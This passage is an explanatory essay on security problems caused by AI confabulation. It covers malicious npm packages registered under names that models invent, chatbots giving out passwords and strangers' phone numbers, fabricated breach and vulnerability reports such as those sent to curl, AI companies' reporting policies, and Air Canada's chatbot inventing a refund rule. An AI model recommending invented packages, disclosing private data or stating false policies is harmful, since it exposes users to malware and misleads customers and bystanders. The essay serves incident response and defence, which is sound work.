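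The motive is uncertain as well. In March 2026 the packages' author contacted Misal and Raj to say the aim was to show organisations that they were vulnerable, with no malicious intent. The researchers softened their wording, and they report that the code doesn't appear to have taken passwords or other secrets, whereas Koi Security had described it as stealing credentials. They remain critical, with good reason, because the packages gave no sign of being research, the author kept changing accounts, and the code collected far more than a demonstration would need, including email and IP addresses. For a company whose computer sent out that data, this was a security incident by NIST's definition, whatever the author intended.

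In Aikido's account of unused-imports, Durnas writes that the company "can't prove what the attackers intend with the names". The package was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, more than three months after its exposure. Durnas suggests that these downloads may come from AI recommendations, old instructions on websites, or other packages that require it and install it automatically.

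In August 2026 someone published more than 700 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes the attack as slopsquatting in its headline, but its text says only that the names appear to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the researcher Paul McCarty to the same effect. If the names were randomly generated, they would have nothing to do with a model's errors.

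One name in Churilov's data fits the pattern better, because a model invented it in April and somebody later published malware under it. But there is no evidence that the attacker got the name from a model or that any programmer installed the package because a model suggested it.

Churchill reports, at second hand, that a coding agent recommended a package to an engineer at the software firm Softjourn, and that an attacker had already filled it with malicious code. The firm requires staff to check any package that an AI recommends. The engineer found that the repository was only a few days old and had almost no downloads, and didn't install it. If the account is accurate, the attack was one command away from succeeding. Invented names are a proven way to get code onto other people's machines, but evidence that criminals have profited from them is still limited.

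### Hazard, near miss and incident

The react-codeshift case helps show when an invented package becomes a security matter. From October 2025 to 14 January 2026, the name was a hazard, because repositories contained an installation command that would fail while the name was unregistered but could cause harm if someone registered it. Once Eriksen had registered the name, each installation by an agent was a near miss, since the agent ran a stranger's package that was harmless only because Eriksen had published it. If a criminal had registered the name and published malware, the same installation would have been an incident.

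The AI's answer would have been the same before and after an attacker registered the package, as with the invented password that an employee later put into use. A search that finds no such package today therefore doesn't show that the name will be safe next week.

The Softjourn case was also a near miss, but a safeguard prevented the harm rather than luck. Registering malware under an invented name is harder to classify. For a company that hasn't installed the package, it is still a hazard, but now an urgent one because the malicious package is available to install.

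It is safer for a company that finds an unfamiliar package on one of its computers to treat the installation as an incident, rather than a near miss, until someone has established what ran at the time. PhantomRaven's code, for example, sat on outside servers, where the author could change it at any time. In March 2026 the author replaced the data-collecting code on one server with a harmless three-line script, without altering anything on npm. Anyone who inspected those packages afterwards would have found nothing wrong, even if an installation a week earlier had sent data out.

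### Who could be told at each stage

While the name is only a hazard, the registry is probably the most useful place to report it, because the registry can block the name for everybody, whereas each provider can correct only its own models. This depends on whether the registry accepts reports. PyPI's security team reviewed Churilov's list, but npm no longer took reports from outsiders through its security mailbox, and its support site sent him to a reward programme for software flaws, which didn't suit his findings. The provider is worth telling too, although whether it handles a hallucination as a security report depends on its own rules. If the name has spread to a skill or a project's instructions, whoever maintains the file can delete the name. Telling the public is harder to justify at this stage, because most readers could do little with a list of unregistered names and an attacker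 could use it, although the accidental publication of Churilov's list had no detectable effect.

After a near miss, there are specific people to warn. The company whose agent installed the package can search its other systems for the command and find out who else received the same advice. Eriksen couldn't contact those people directly because download counts don't identify anyone. So he published the package's name, a command to search for it, and the names of the two real tools to use instead. Publishing carried little risk because he already controlled the package.

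An incident calls for quick action and wider notice. The registry can remove the malware, and the security team can cancel any passwords or access keys the code could have read. If the computer held customers' personal data, the customers and a regulator may also need to know. A public record helps companies that haven't yet noticed the malware. OSV (2025), a database of flaws and malware in open-source software, lists unused-imports and the affected version number, so anyone can check the entry against what they have installed.

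Removing the package doesn't correct the assistant that recommended it, as the 23 names with a history of malware show. The provider should therefore also receive a report of the incident that includes the question, the model's answer and the time of the installation. A saved answer from before the installation would also directly link a model's recommendation to an infected computer, a link that the reports on PhantomRaven lack.

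## Invented credentials and private details in chatbot answers

A password or phone number that a chatbot invents may already belong to someone, whereas an invented package name can do nothing until somebody registers it. Suppose a customer writes to a company's security team, "your chatbot just gave me an internal password." The team can't tell from the message alone whether the chatbot leaked a real password, made one up, or made one up that happens to be real.

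NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes guidance on the accounts and keys that software uses to identify itself, uses the term "hallucinated disclosure" for cases where people treat a model's false statement as a real exposure of sensitive information because it sounds authoritative. In one example, an assistant invents the format of a database password, a helpdesk analyst logs it as a live secret, and staff change passwords unnecessarily. The group advises getting independent evidence from scanners, logs, password vaults or identity records before acting. That is sensible before a large step such as warning customers. But a team with good reason to suspect a particular account shouldn't wait for proof before changing its password, because the change usually causes little trouble compared with leaving the account open.

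### Checking whether the string works

It is better to ask whoever runs the system whether a reported password is real than to try it on a login page. Wrong attempts can lock the account, the server may record the string in a readable log, and a correct attempt logs the tester into an account they may not be authorized to use. Most systems store a password as a hash, a scrambled value from which nobody can practically recover a strong password. An administrator can hash the reported string in the same way and compare the result with the stored value, without logging in. For access keys, the team can search the vault where the company stores them.

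The team should also check the string against old passwords if the system keeps their hashes. A string that fails today may have worked last month. In that case the chatbot may have leaked a real but expired secret, and the document that contained it may also contain the current one. Companies also forget about test servers and suppliers' websites, so the team often hasn't tried the string everywhere it might work.

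If the string seems to belong to another organisation, the team has no right to try it there and should report it to that organisation privately. The customer shouldn't try it either. The customer can help most by sending the whole chat, the time it took place, and an honest account of what they did with the string. The team should keep the string out of ordinary tickets and emails, since it could leak from any copy.

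A match still doesn't prove a leak, because some passwords are easy to guess. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 reports like this one, of which 100 are leaks and 9,900 are inventions. Half of the leaked passwords still work, which makes 50. The inventions are strings like "Winter2026!", each with one chance in 200 of opening at least one account at the firm, so about 50 of those work as well. A working password would then be as likely to be a lucky guess as a leak. (These figures are only for illustration.)

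An access key of 32 random hexadecimal characters, by contrast, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Even with a billion keys in use, the probability that an invented key would match one of them is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, so if a key in a chatbot's answer works, somebody or something copied it.

### Tracing where it came from

Next, before anyone edits a document or resets the chatbot, the team should collect and save everything the model received before it answered: the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any retrieved documents, tool output or saved memory of earlier chats. If the exact string appears in this material, the model almost certainly got it from there.

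The string's presence doesn't yet make the answer a leak, because the person who received it may have been entitled to it. The customer may have typed the password earlier in the same chat, in which case the chatbot only repeated it. An employee may have asked about something in a handbook that all staff can read. (The handbook shouldn't contain a password, but that is a separate problem.)

If the string appears only in documents written after the chat, someone may have copied it from the chatbot's answer, as with the invented backup-server password that an employee later adopted.

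An exact search can miss a password that breaks across two lines or sits inside a scanned image. The team can get better evidence by changing one thing at a time. First, it replaces the password with a marker string in a test copy of the suspected document and asks the chatbot the same question. If the chatbot returns the marker, it is reading that document. The team can also disconnect every document and ask again. If the chatbot still returns the original password, the password comes from the model's training or the model is making it up.

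A control question helps distinguish a made-up password from a leaked one. The team asks the chatbot for the administrator password of a server that doesn't exist. If it gives the same string as it did for the real server, it is probably making up a likely-looking password. If it gives that string only for the real server, a leak is more likely. The company can search for the string in any data it used to fine-tune the model, but only the provider can search the rest of the training data.

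### Why asking again does not settle it

Asking the chatbot again in the same chat, which many people try first, is an almost useless check because the model's earlier answer is now part of its input and the model can copy it. A fresh chat is better, but some systems always choose the most probable next word, so they tend to repeat their answer to an identical question whether or not it is true.

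Models also tend to repeat the same inventions. Qué!'s *La IA siempre inventa los mismos nombres falsos* (2026) gives "Elena Vaquez" and "Marcus Chen" as names that AI systems keep producing, and Genbeta's *¿Quién es Elías, el farero?* (2026) describes a lighthouse keeper called Elías who keeps appearing when people ask for a story. Stories need invented characters, so these aren't errors, but they show that a model can produce the same name repeatedly with no real person behind it. All five models in Churilov's package experiment invented the same 104 names, so agreement between models from different companies doesn't prove that an answer is real either.

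A string can also be real and recur across answers without being a secret. Software manuals often print a sample access key to show what one looks like, and a model may have memorized it.

Getting a different answer each time makes invention more likely but doesn't prove it. The software may retrieve different documents on each attempt, or someone may have quietly fixed the permissions since the first answer. A model that has memorised a password may also produce it only occasionally. If it does so in one attempt out of 50, a team that asks 20 times has about a two-thirds chance of never seeing it.

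### Real phone numbers for the wrong businesses

In August 2026 a woman sent a WhatsApp message to Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer, demanding a refund from an online pharmacy. When he told her he was a private individual, she sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave his number as the pharmacy's. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…*, reports at least eight such calls and messages between August and October. One person wanted a used mountain bike, another asked about an order of mangoes in Toledo, and a third wanted to know where to bring a car for cleaning. When Fernando could find out how people had got his number, the source was usually Gemini Flash. In one case, ChatGPT had given it to a Russian man looking for work as a cook.

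Experts disagree about the cause. Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects that it used to belong to a company. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, the AI safety researcher Linda Petrini thinks the number may have appeared on commercial web pages and ended up in the training data. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may have generated it without such a source. He points out that they don't produce digits perfectly randomly, so some combinations can come up repeatedly. Google also called it a possible hallucination.

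An ordinary web search for the number found nothing, which makes a page that is now online a less likely source, though the models could still have learned the number from an old page. The range of businesses provides a weak check, similar to the control question about the non-existent server. A number from one company's old page would be more likely to come up for that company, or at least for its trade, but this one came up for a pharmacy, a bicycle shop and a restaurant. This slightly favours Hernández-Orallo's explanation, although a sample number that a web designer left on many different sites would produce the same pattern. ChatGPT's involvement doesn't settle the question, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and could share either a memorised number or a tendency to produce certain digits. Google and OpenAI could investigate further by searching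 their training data for the number.

This has happened to others besides Fernando. Gizmodo (2026), summarising an investigation by MIT Technology Review, mentions a software developer in Israel who began getting customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Futurism reported that strangers added the Business Insider journalist Rob Price to a WhatsApp group and asked him questions in Spanish. They had saved his number as "Meta AI", and one shared a screenshot of an exchange with Meta's chatbot. It was unclear how or why the chatbot had given out the number.

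The best-known case is from June 2025, when a user in Britain asked Meta's assistant on WhatsApp for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's phone number. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) calls this a leak in its title but doesn't establish where the number came from. Its AI-generated explanation, which isn't an official OECD view, classes the event as an AI incident because the error harmed someone's privacy. That reasoning would also apply if the assistant had invented the number.

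### When a guess belongs to someone

Chance matches are much more common for phone numbers than for random keys. Suppose a country has 100 million possible mobile numbers, of which 60 million are in use. A number picked at random has a 60 percent chance of belonging to somebody, but only a one in 100 million chance of being the number of the particular person the user asked about. Models don't pick evenly, so the real rates will differ, but the contrast is still useful to an investigator. If a chatbot gives a stranger's number as a pharmacy's, it may well have guessed, but if it gives a named person's correct number, that number very probably came from a source.

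*AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, describes research by the doctoral student Yael Eiger and her collaborators, who are studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information about individuals. A chatbot that succeeds at this is almost certainly drawing on real data, either from its training or from a search.

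One way to decide the hard cases is by where the information came from. On this view, a chatbot that produces Fernando's number by chance hasn't disclosed anything about him, because it had no information about him to disclose. Someone who dials random digits also reaches strangers, and nobody would call that a data leak. This view is also practical, because the repair depends on the source. If the number came from a customer file, every other customer in the file may be exposed and the file needs to be secured, which isn't the case if the model made the number up.

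The alternative is to classify an answer by its effect. The main argument for this is that Fernando gets the calls wherever his number came from. Similarly, if a guessed password opens a live account, anyone who reads the chat can get in, and a customer who loses money is harmed even if the password was a coincidence. The effect is also easier to establish. A team can find out in an hour whether a password works, but Fernando, Google and two experts haven't been able to say where his number came from.

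Looking only at the source would also miss the most serious exposure in Fernando's case, in which he received a stranger's private health information. One woman, who thought she was writing to a clinic, sent him her name, her photograph and a question about a gynaecological laser treatment. No clinic's security had failed, and the same thing would have happened even if the model had made up every digit.

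Judging an answer only by its effect also has a weakness. Suppose a chatbot gives a customer an expired password from a private document. The password opens nothing, so the answer has no effect, but it shows that outsiders can reach the document's contents, and it would be reckless to wait until the chatbot reveals a current password.

So it seems best to respond to a string as a security incident if it opens a live account, wherever it came from, or if it came from a private source, even if it no longer works. This fits NIST's definition of a security incident, which doesn't depend on how the danger arose. A string that neither works nor comes from a private source is a confabulation, and the team can handle it as a fault in the chatbot.

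If a chatbot invents a phone number that belongs to a stranger, giving it out can harm that person, which makes it an AI incident, though not a security incident in the ordinary sense. The provider should stop the model from giving out the number, and could do so by filtering the chatbot's output, without retraining. Petrini says Fernando can use his rights under the GDPR to ask Google and OpenAI to remove it. If the number is invented, the provider has no record linking it to Fernando and can't warn him, so he or one of the callers has to report it before the provider can act.

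### What AI companies accept as a security report

Many AI companies would not treat such a report as a security matter. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI companies handle reports of vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could lead to a security incident. They found no public reporting channel at 36 percent of the companies. Another 40 percent ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who report valid flaws. Only 48 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned AI flaws. Seven policies mentioned hallucination; one accepted reports of it and six excluded them.

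| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Disclosure of information | 7 | 2 |
| Leakage of data | 4 | 2 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The sample is small, but the pattern is clear. Companies accept problems that they define by the damage to security and tend to reject those that they define by what the model said. The wording of a report can therefore determine whether a company accepts it. "Your chatbot hallucinated a password" falls into the category that companies exclude most consistently, while "your chatbot gave me a password that opens a customer's account" describes access to data, which no policy in the sample excluded.

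A careful customer who sees a password in a chatbot's answer can't say whether it works, because they haven't tried it. If the company requires proof of damage before it looks at a report, it rewards people who log in to other people's accounts. A better rule would be for the company to test any plausible credential itself when someone reports one.

Piao and colleagues also collected the companies' reasons for excluding AI problems in general, not only hallucination. Eight companies pointed to a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the problem couldn't be reproduced. Amazon says in its policy that hallucination issues may have "no clear application security impact".

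Amazon's reason is a good one when the password doesn't give access to anything. The argument from expected behaviour, as when Skyscanner describes some problems as "acceptable behavior from LLM models", is weaker. A company that runs a language model should expect some false answers, but it should also expect to deal with the consequences. Engineers need to reproduce a fault to test a repair, but they can change a live password without reproducing the fault, and they should not wait to do so because the password is exposed the first time a chatbot gives it out.

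Piao and colleagues identify nine companies that actively encourage reports of AI flaws, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Five of them allow exceptions for demonstrable harm. Under one rule quoted in the study, a problem qualifies only when someone uses the model's output to "change the state of a victim's account or data". Read strictly, this would exclude Fernando's case, since nobody altered any account or data of his. It would even exclude an invented password that let a stranger read a customer's messages without changing them, although the company would presumably accept that as a data access problem.

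The four largest Western providers of chatbots and AI assistants differed in the policies that the study collected, which run to August 2025:

- OpenAI excluded problems with the model itself from its bounty, on the grounds that they "cannot be fixed directly", and offered a separate channel without rewards.
- Google sent reports of abuse risks to a dedicated programme, because such risks are "often inherent to product features".
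- Microsoft published a table for grading the severity of AI flaws. One category covers inputs that reliably produce a highly unexpected output, which would not fit an invented password that changes with every attempt.
- Anthropic said it would "actively seek any reports on model safety concerns".

In these statements, none of the companies promises a reward for an ordinary false answer. They were revising their rules often at the time, so they have probably changed them since. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes to the policies of 46 companies between 2018 and 2025, and Microsoft made the most.

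*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later review of 12 systems for reporting AI problems, covers three of the four. It lists the main forms at Anthropic and Google as accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the company's own products. OpenAI has two forms, one for vulnerabilities and one for harmful content. The content form is the more natural place to report a stranger's phone number, but it is the only one of these four forms that does not provide for sharing reports with other organisations or disclosing them publicly. Fernando's number came from both Gemini and ChatGPT, so a report to OpenAI through that form would not address Gemini's answers.

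### The case for wider reporting

Longpre and colleagues argue that this separation is a fault of the whole system. Researchers told Longpre's team that they often didn't know where to send a report. Anyone reporting a problem that affects several companies' models has to fill in several forms, each with different questions, and the companies don't pass reports on by default. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously.

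FLARE-AI is an open-source form for reporting AI flaws. Before designing it, its creators consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They define a "flaw" as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The first questions sort the report by type, and the answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory. The form then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and users can download it or send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once.

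This would be a clear improvement for someone in Fernando's position. He wouldn't have to prove that his number had leaked, or even know the difference between a leak and a confabulation, and one report could go to both companies. But he might struggle to supply the details that developers want. They told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model's version, how the person reached it (through a website, say, or another company's product) and the location, whereas Fernando had only what other people's screenshots showed.

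Piao and colleagues provide some statistical support for wider reporting. They linked 47 of the companies to 320 incidents in a public database and found that 41 percent concerned discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, yet only 5 percent of companies accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the database relies heavily on news coverage, which favours visible mistakes over less visible security failures. They recommend separate channels for safety reports and better tracking of trends, but do not ask companies to treat these problems as vulnerabilities.

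The companies' best reply is that a bug bounty is the wrong tool. A normal software flaw has a location in the code, and an engineer can remove it by correcting that code. OpenAI's policy says false and harmful outputs "are not standalone vulnerabilities" and usually take substantial research to solve. Paying for each one would reward people for collecting errors that everybody knows exist, when security teams already receive floods of false vulnerability reports. Piao and colleagues note that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar of a false sentence, a comparison that helps the companies' case.

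The comparison doesn't quite fit a chatbot that supplies the false sentence itself. The companies are right about payment, but that isn't a reason to refuse the report. Even if a provider can't prevent its model from ever inventing a phone number, it may still be able to block the model from giving out Fernando's number, which keeps ringing. It can also block a password that turns out to work and warn the account's owner.

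The general argument for sharing reports applies less well to passwords, which require more caution. Sending a report to five organisations at once is useful when several chatbots give out a stranger's phone number, provided the recipients keep the number private. If the report contains a live password, five more organisations can open the account. Anyone who reports a possible credential should send the string only to the company whose system it might open, through a private channel, and leave it out of every other copy of the report.

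## Reports of breaches and software flaws that never existed

A language model can fabricate a report of a security incident, such as a claim that hackers have stolen a company's customer data or that a widely used program has a dangerous flaw. Someone then has to find out whether the report is true, which can occupy a security team for days even if it is false.

### Three false alarms

In CyberScoop's *Ghost breaches* (2026), Mary Catherine Sullivan and Brett Callow describe a company that discovered a detailed news story about a major data breach of its systems. A language model had made up the whole story. A reporter at a reputable outlet followed up on it and asked for comment, and within hours the company was drafting statements about the supposed breach.

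Another company had suffered a real breach and closed its investigation years earlier. When a news site that had covered the breach redesigned its pages, its old articles got new addresses and dates. Search engines listed them as new, AI news aggregators flagged a developing story, and the company had to answer questions about the breach again. In the remaining case, a cybersecurity publication ran an article about an email fraud that cost a British company nearly a billion pounds. The article included AI-invented quotations from a well-known researcher who had never spoken to the publication.

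Unlike the made-up story and quotations, the resurfaced breach isn't a fabrication. The old article may have been accurate apart from its new date. This case is also the easiest of the three to clear up, since the company can point to the original coverage.

Sullivan and Callow work for FTI Consulting, which advises companies on crises like these, so they have a commercial reason to present such crises as a growing threat. They withheld the details, saying that full disclosure could cause harm. An editor's note says CyberScoop confirmed "with the authors" that the events took place, which is weaker evidence than confirmation from the companies. The article's summary says there were no actual breaches, but the text describes only the quotations as invented, so it is unclear whether the billion-pound fraud happened.

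### Europcar's 48.6 million customers

The Europcar case is better documented. On 28 January 2024, someone using the name "Lean" offered 48.6 million of the car rental company's customer records for sale on a criminal forum. The records supposedly included passport numbers and bank details, and Lean posted a sample of 31. According to Kasada's *Europcar*, the company told the news site BleepingComputer that the number of records was wrong and that ChatGPT had probably generated the sample. The street addresses didn't exist, the postcodes didn't match, and the names didn't fit the email addresses. Most importantly, none of the email addresses were in Europcar's database.

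The database check was the strongest evidence because it tested whether the records were Europcar's. The sample's other oddities made it look fake, but couldn't show where it came from.

Experts disagreed about whether AI had made the data. Huseyin Can Yuceel of Picus Security called it an "AI powered hoax" in ITPro's *Nearly 50 million Europcar customer records put up for sale*. Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their details have appeared in a breach, disagreed because many of the email addresses came from earlier breaches, so no AI had invented those. Kasada, a security company, identified Faker, an ordinary software library that produces test data, as a likelier source for the rest. Faker makes up town names by adding standard endings to first names and surnames, which would explain places in the sample such as Lisatown and Mirandabury. Kasada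 had only screenshots to work from, but the match is good evidence for Faker.

Which tool Lean used made no difference to Europcar. Even if it was ChatGPT, the sample would not be a confabulation in the usual sense, because the model would have been asked to produce fake customer records. Lean lied by claiming that the records came from Europcar.

A year later, a hacker did steal data from Europcar. HKU's *Europcar GitLab breach exposes data of up to 200,000 customers* (2025) reports that the hacker took source code and personal information from the company's code repositories. A company that has disproved one breach claim still has to check later ones.

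### False records in a real breach

In August 2026 the criminal group ShinyHunters published data from Carhartt, an American maker of work clothes. In *A Cautionary Tale About Data Breach Claims, Verification and Carhartt*, Hunt (2026) describes first counting 24.9 million email addresses, close to a figure another site had already published. With the help of an AI agent, he then noticed that the customer records were implausible. In the files he sampled, birth years were spread evenly from 1924 to 1992, and about as many customers came from Lesotho as from the United States.

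These records came from a standard set of artificial data for testing databases. Carhartt had apparently stored it alongside its real customer records, and the thieves took both. After Hunt removed the test data and duplicates, about 13 million addresses remained. He concluded that the breach was almost certainly real.

More than 11 million of the published Carhartt addresses were fake, but real customers' data was also exposed. A company that finds obviously fake records in a sample therefore still has to check whether other records are real.

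### Invented flaws in curl

False reports of software flaws have a longer public record, largely because of curl, a free program for transferring data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about 30 billion installations. In 2019 the project began paying rewards for reports of security flaws, and by mid-2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine reports. But Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20 percent of that year's submissions were AI "slop", and that only about 5 percent of all submissions had turned out to be real vulnerabilities.

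Stenberg (2026) dissects one of these reports in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The report described a faulty function that did not exist and a crash that did not happen. It also included a fabricated session from a debugger, a tool for examining a running program.

Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours per person, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight such reports arrived in a single week. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl, so one invented flaw could use up all of that time.

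The project tried several remedies. According to LWN, which covers open-source software, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He also shamed some of them publicly, which helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards. Submissions fell substantially, but the project had moved to a different reporting site at the same time, and Stenberg acknowledged in *curl security moves again* (2026) that this might explain part of the drop.

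### When most of the reports are true

The reports soon came back, but most now described real faults. In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), Stenberg wrote that invented reports had been "practically gone" since spring, even though all of the hundreds of reports in recent months had involved AI. He rejected the advice to ignore the reports, because that would leave real flaws in software that people use every day.

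AI tools now more often exaggerate a flaw than invent one. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, though they might have confirmed more under the looser definition of a vulnerability they had used until recently. They classed 36 of the others as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. That last report recommended replacing correct code with a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

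Good reports also take longer to assess than bad ones, and there are far more of them. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and that his wife had become worried about his working hours. By late October, the number was about ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly email. The project then decided to handle reports of low and medium severity in public so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg (2026) accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, which is why curl keeps the serious ones private.

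A scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that the software has no flaws either. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that his company's system found six real flaws in curl within days of two leading AI scanners finding none.

### What a company must check before it says "no breach"

A company has the same difficulty with its own systems, because it has to show that something did not happen. If a reporter calls about a breach that nobody at the company has heard of, it usually makes sense to start by asking where the story came from. If the only source is a single machine-written article, and there is no stolen data, ransom note or named witness, little reason remains to suspect a breach. The company should still check any specific details, such as the name of a server, because the article could include information from a real leak.

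If there is a sample, the company should compare it with its customer database, as Europcar did. It should also check old backups, test systems and suppliers' copies, because a thief may have taken the data from any of these. Then it needs to search its logs for unusual logins and large exports around the time of the supposed theft. If the logs are incomplete, the company can say it found no evidence of a breach, but it can't rule one out.

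One of Kasada's analysts took about five minutes to decide that the Europcar data was probably fake, but ruling out an intrusion takes much more work, and a criminal can force many companies to do it at once. In January 2026, a supposed ransomware group called 0APT listed about 200 victims within its first week online. Many of the names seemed to be artificially generated, but others belonged to real companies. Intel 471's *Likely fake ransomware operator 0APT causes panic* (2026) says that the list reportedly led some of these companies to start incident response. GuidePoint Security's *0APT and the victims who weren't* describes at least two that found no intrusion after an in-depth review. The files the group claimed to have stolen were empty or contained random data, according to Halcyon (2026).

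Those companies had good reason to check, because two other gangs, Babuk2 and FunkSec, also started with unsubstantiated lists of victims and later had confirmed ones, according to CyberScoop. None of these accounts gives the cost of the work, but a claim of this size usually takes up the time of lawyers and senior managers as well as the security team.

### When to speak

Sullivan and Callow say that "silence is no longer neutral", because when a company says nothing, AI systems will use whatever information they can find. Their firm sells communications advice, so it benefits from this conclusion. A better argument for it in the same article is that criminals can exploit a false story by emailing customers about the "known incident" or by phoning employees and posing as the response team. A customer who has heard nothing from the company has little way of telling that such an email is a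 fraud.

Denying a breach too early can do more damage. If the claim turns out to be true, customers who believed the denial will not have changed their passwords or watched their bank accounts. Announcing a breach too early also causes harm. In *Data breach claims are often poorly researched, unsubstantiated and ultimately fake*, Hunt recalls checking a supposed breach of the dating service Zoosk before loading it into his site. If he hadn't, he would have alarmed his subscribers and "unfairly implicated the company".

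A company can avoid both mistakes by saying what it has checked so far. A good first statement from Europcar would have been "We are investigating this claim, and none of the email addresses in the published sample are in our customer database." The guess about ChatGPT didn't strengthen the denial and gave the press something else to argue about. TechRadar's *Europcar denies data breach affecting 50 million customers* put it in the headline.

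Some people may deserve a warning even when the company has nothing to report. The Europcar sample contained real email addresses from older breaches, and their owners might want to know that criminals were still sharing them. When Hunt asked users of his site about such cases, everyone who replied wanted to be told. In *Introducing fabricated data breaches to Have I Been Pwned*, he explains that he labels these collections "fabricated" because "fake" would suggest that nothing in them is real.

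### An investigation is not yet an incident

Under NIST's definition, a false story about a breach is not a security incident at the company it names, because the story hasn't endangered the company's data or systems. The company still has to investigate, and it helps to keep separate records of investigations and incidents. curl does something similar with reported flaws. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the maintainers label each one "ASSESS" until they have decided whether it is a vulnerability. They then label it "NONE" or give it a severity level, and they can reconsider a "NONE" if someone makes a convincing argument.

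A company could open an investigation when it receives a credible claim and record an incident once it finds evidence of one. As with a suspect password, it shouldn't wait for proof before saving its logs or closing the account involved.

European guidance makes a similar distinction. *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives the example of a customer who reports an email that impersonates a company and contains real details of his dealings with it. After a short investigation, the company finds an intruder in its network and signs of access to personal data. The company counts as "aware" of a breach only at that point, and the deadline for telling the regulator runs from then. How long the investigation may last is less clear. Tavares, commenting on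 a draft, asked whether "short" meant a day, a week or a month.

A false report can be an AI incident without being a security incident. *AI Systems Cause Security and Operational Risks in Cybersecurity and Forensics*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies false AI-written reports of flaws in Apple's software as an AI incident because they overburdened reviewers and raised costs.

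Acting on a false report can also cause a real security incident. A company that shuts down its online shop to contain an imaginary intruder locks out its own customers. If curl's maintainers had accepted the backwards patch, they would have shipped a new vulnerability in the next version.

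## Invented company policies at Air Canada and Cursor

In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a bereaved customer how to claim a discount after flying, which the airline did not allow. In April 2025, a support bot at Cursor, an AI coding assistant, told users about a login rule that a company founder later said did not exist. Nobody broke into a system and no data got out in either case, so neither answer was a security incident under NIST's definition. But customers relied on false statements made in the companies' names, and at least one lost money.

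### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The Civil Resolution Tribunal quoted this reply in its decision on the dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The reply also linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out requests made after travel was complete.

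Moffatt paid C$794.98 for a flight to Toronto and C$845.38 for one back. An Air Canada agent had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the agent mentioned when to apply. Moffatt sent in the form on 17 November. (That was a day before the return flight, so the second ticket might have qualified even under the real policy, but the decision doesn't discuss this.)

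On 8 February 2023, after Moffatt had sent a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still didn't pay the refund, and Moffatt took the case to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

### Negligent misrepresentation

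Moffatt had no lawyer and didn't name a legal ground for the claim. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided it, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which roughly means causing someone a loss by carelessly telling them something untrue. A claimant has to prove five things:

- The company owed the customer a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
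- The customer reasonably relied on it.
- The customer suffered a loss as a result.

Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. It answered the negligence claim by arguing that he could have found the right answer on its own web page, which contradicted the chatbot. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, so he found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full price.

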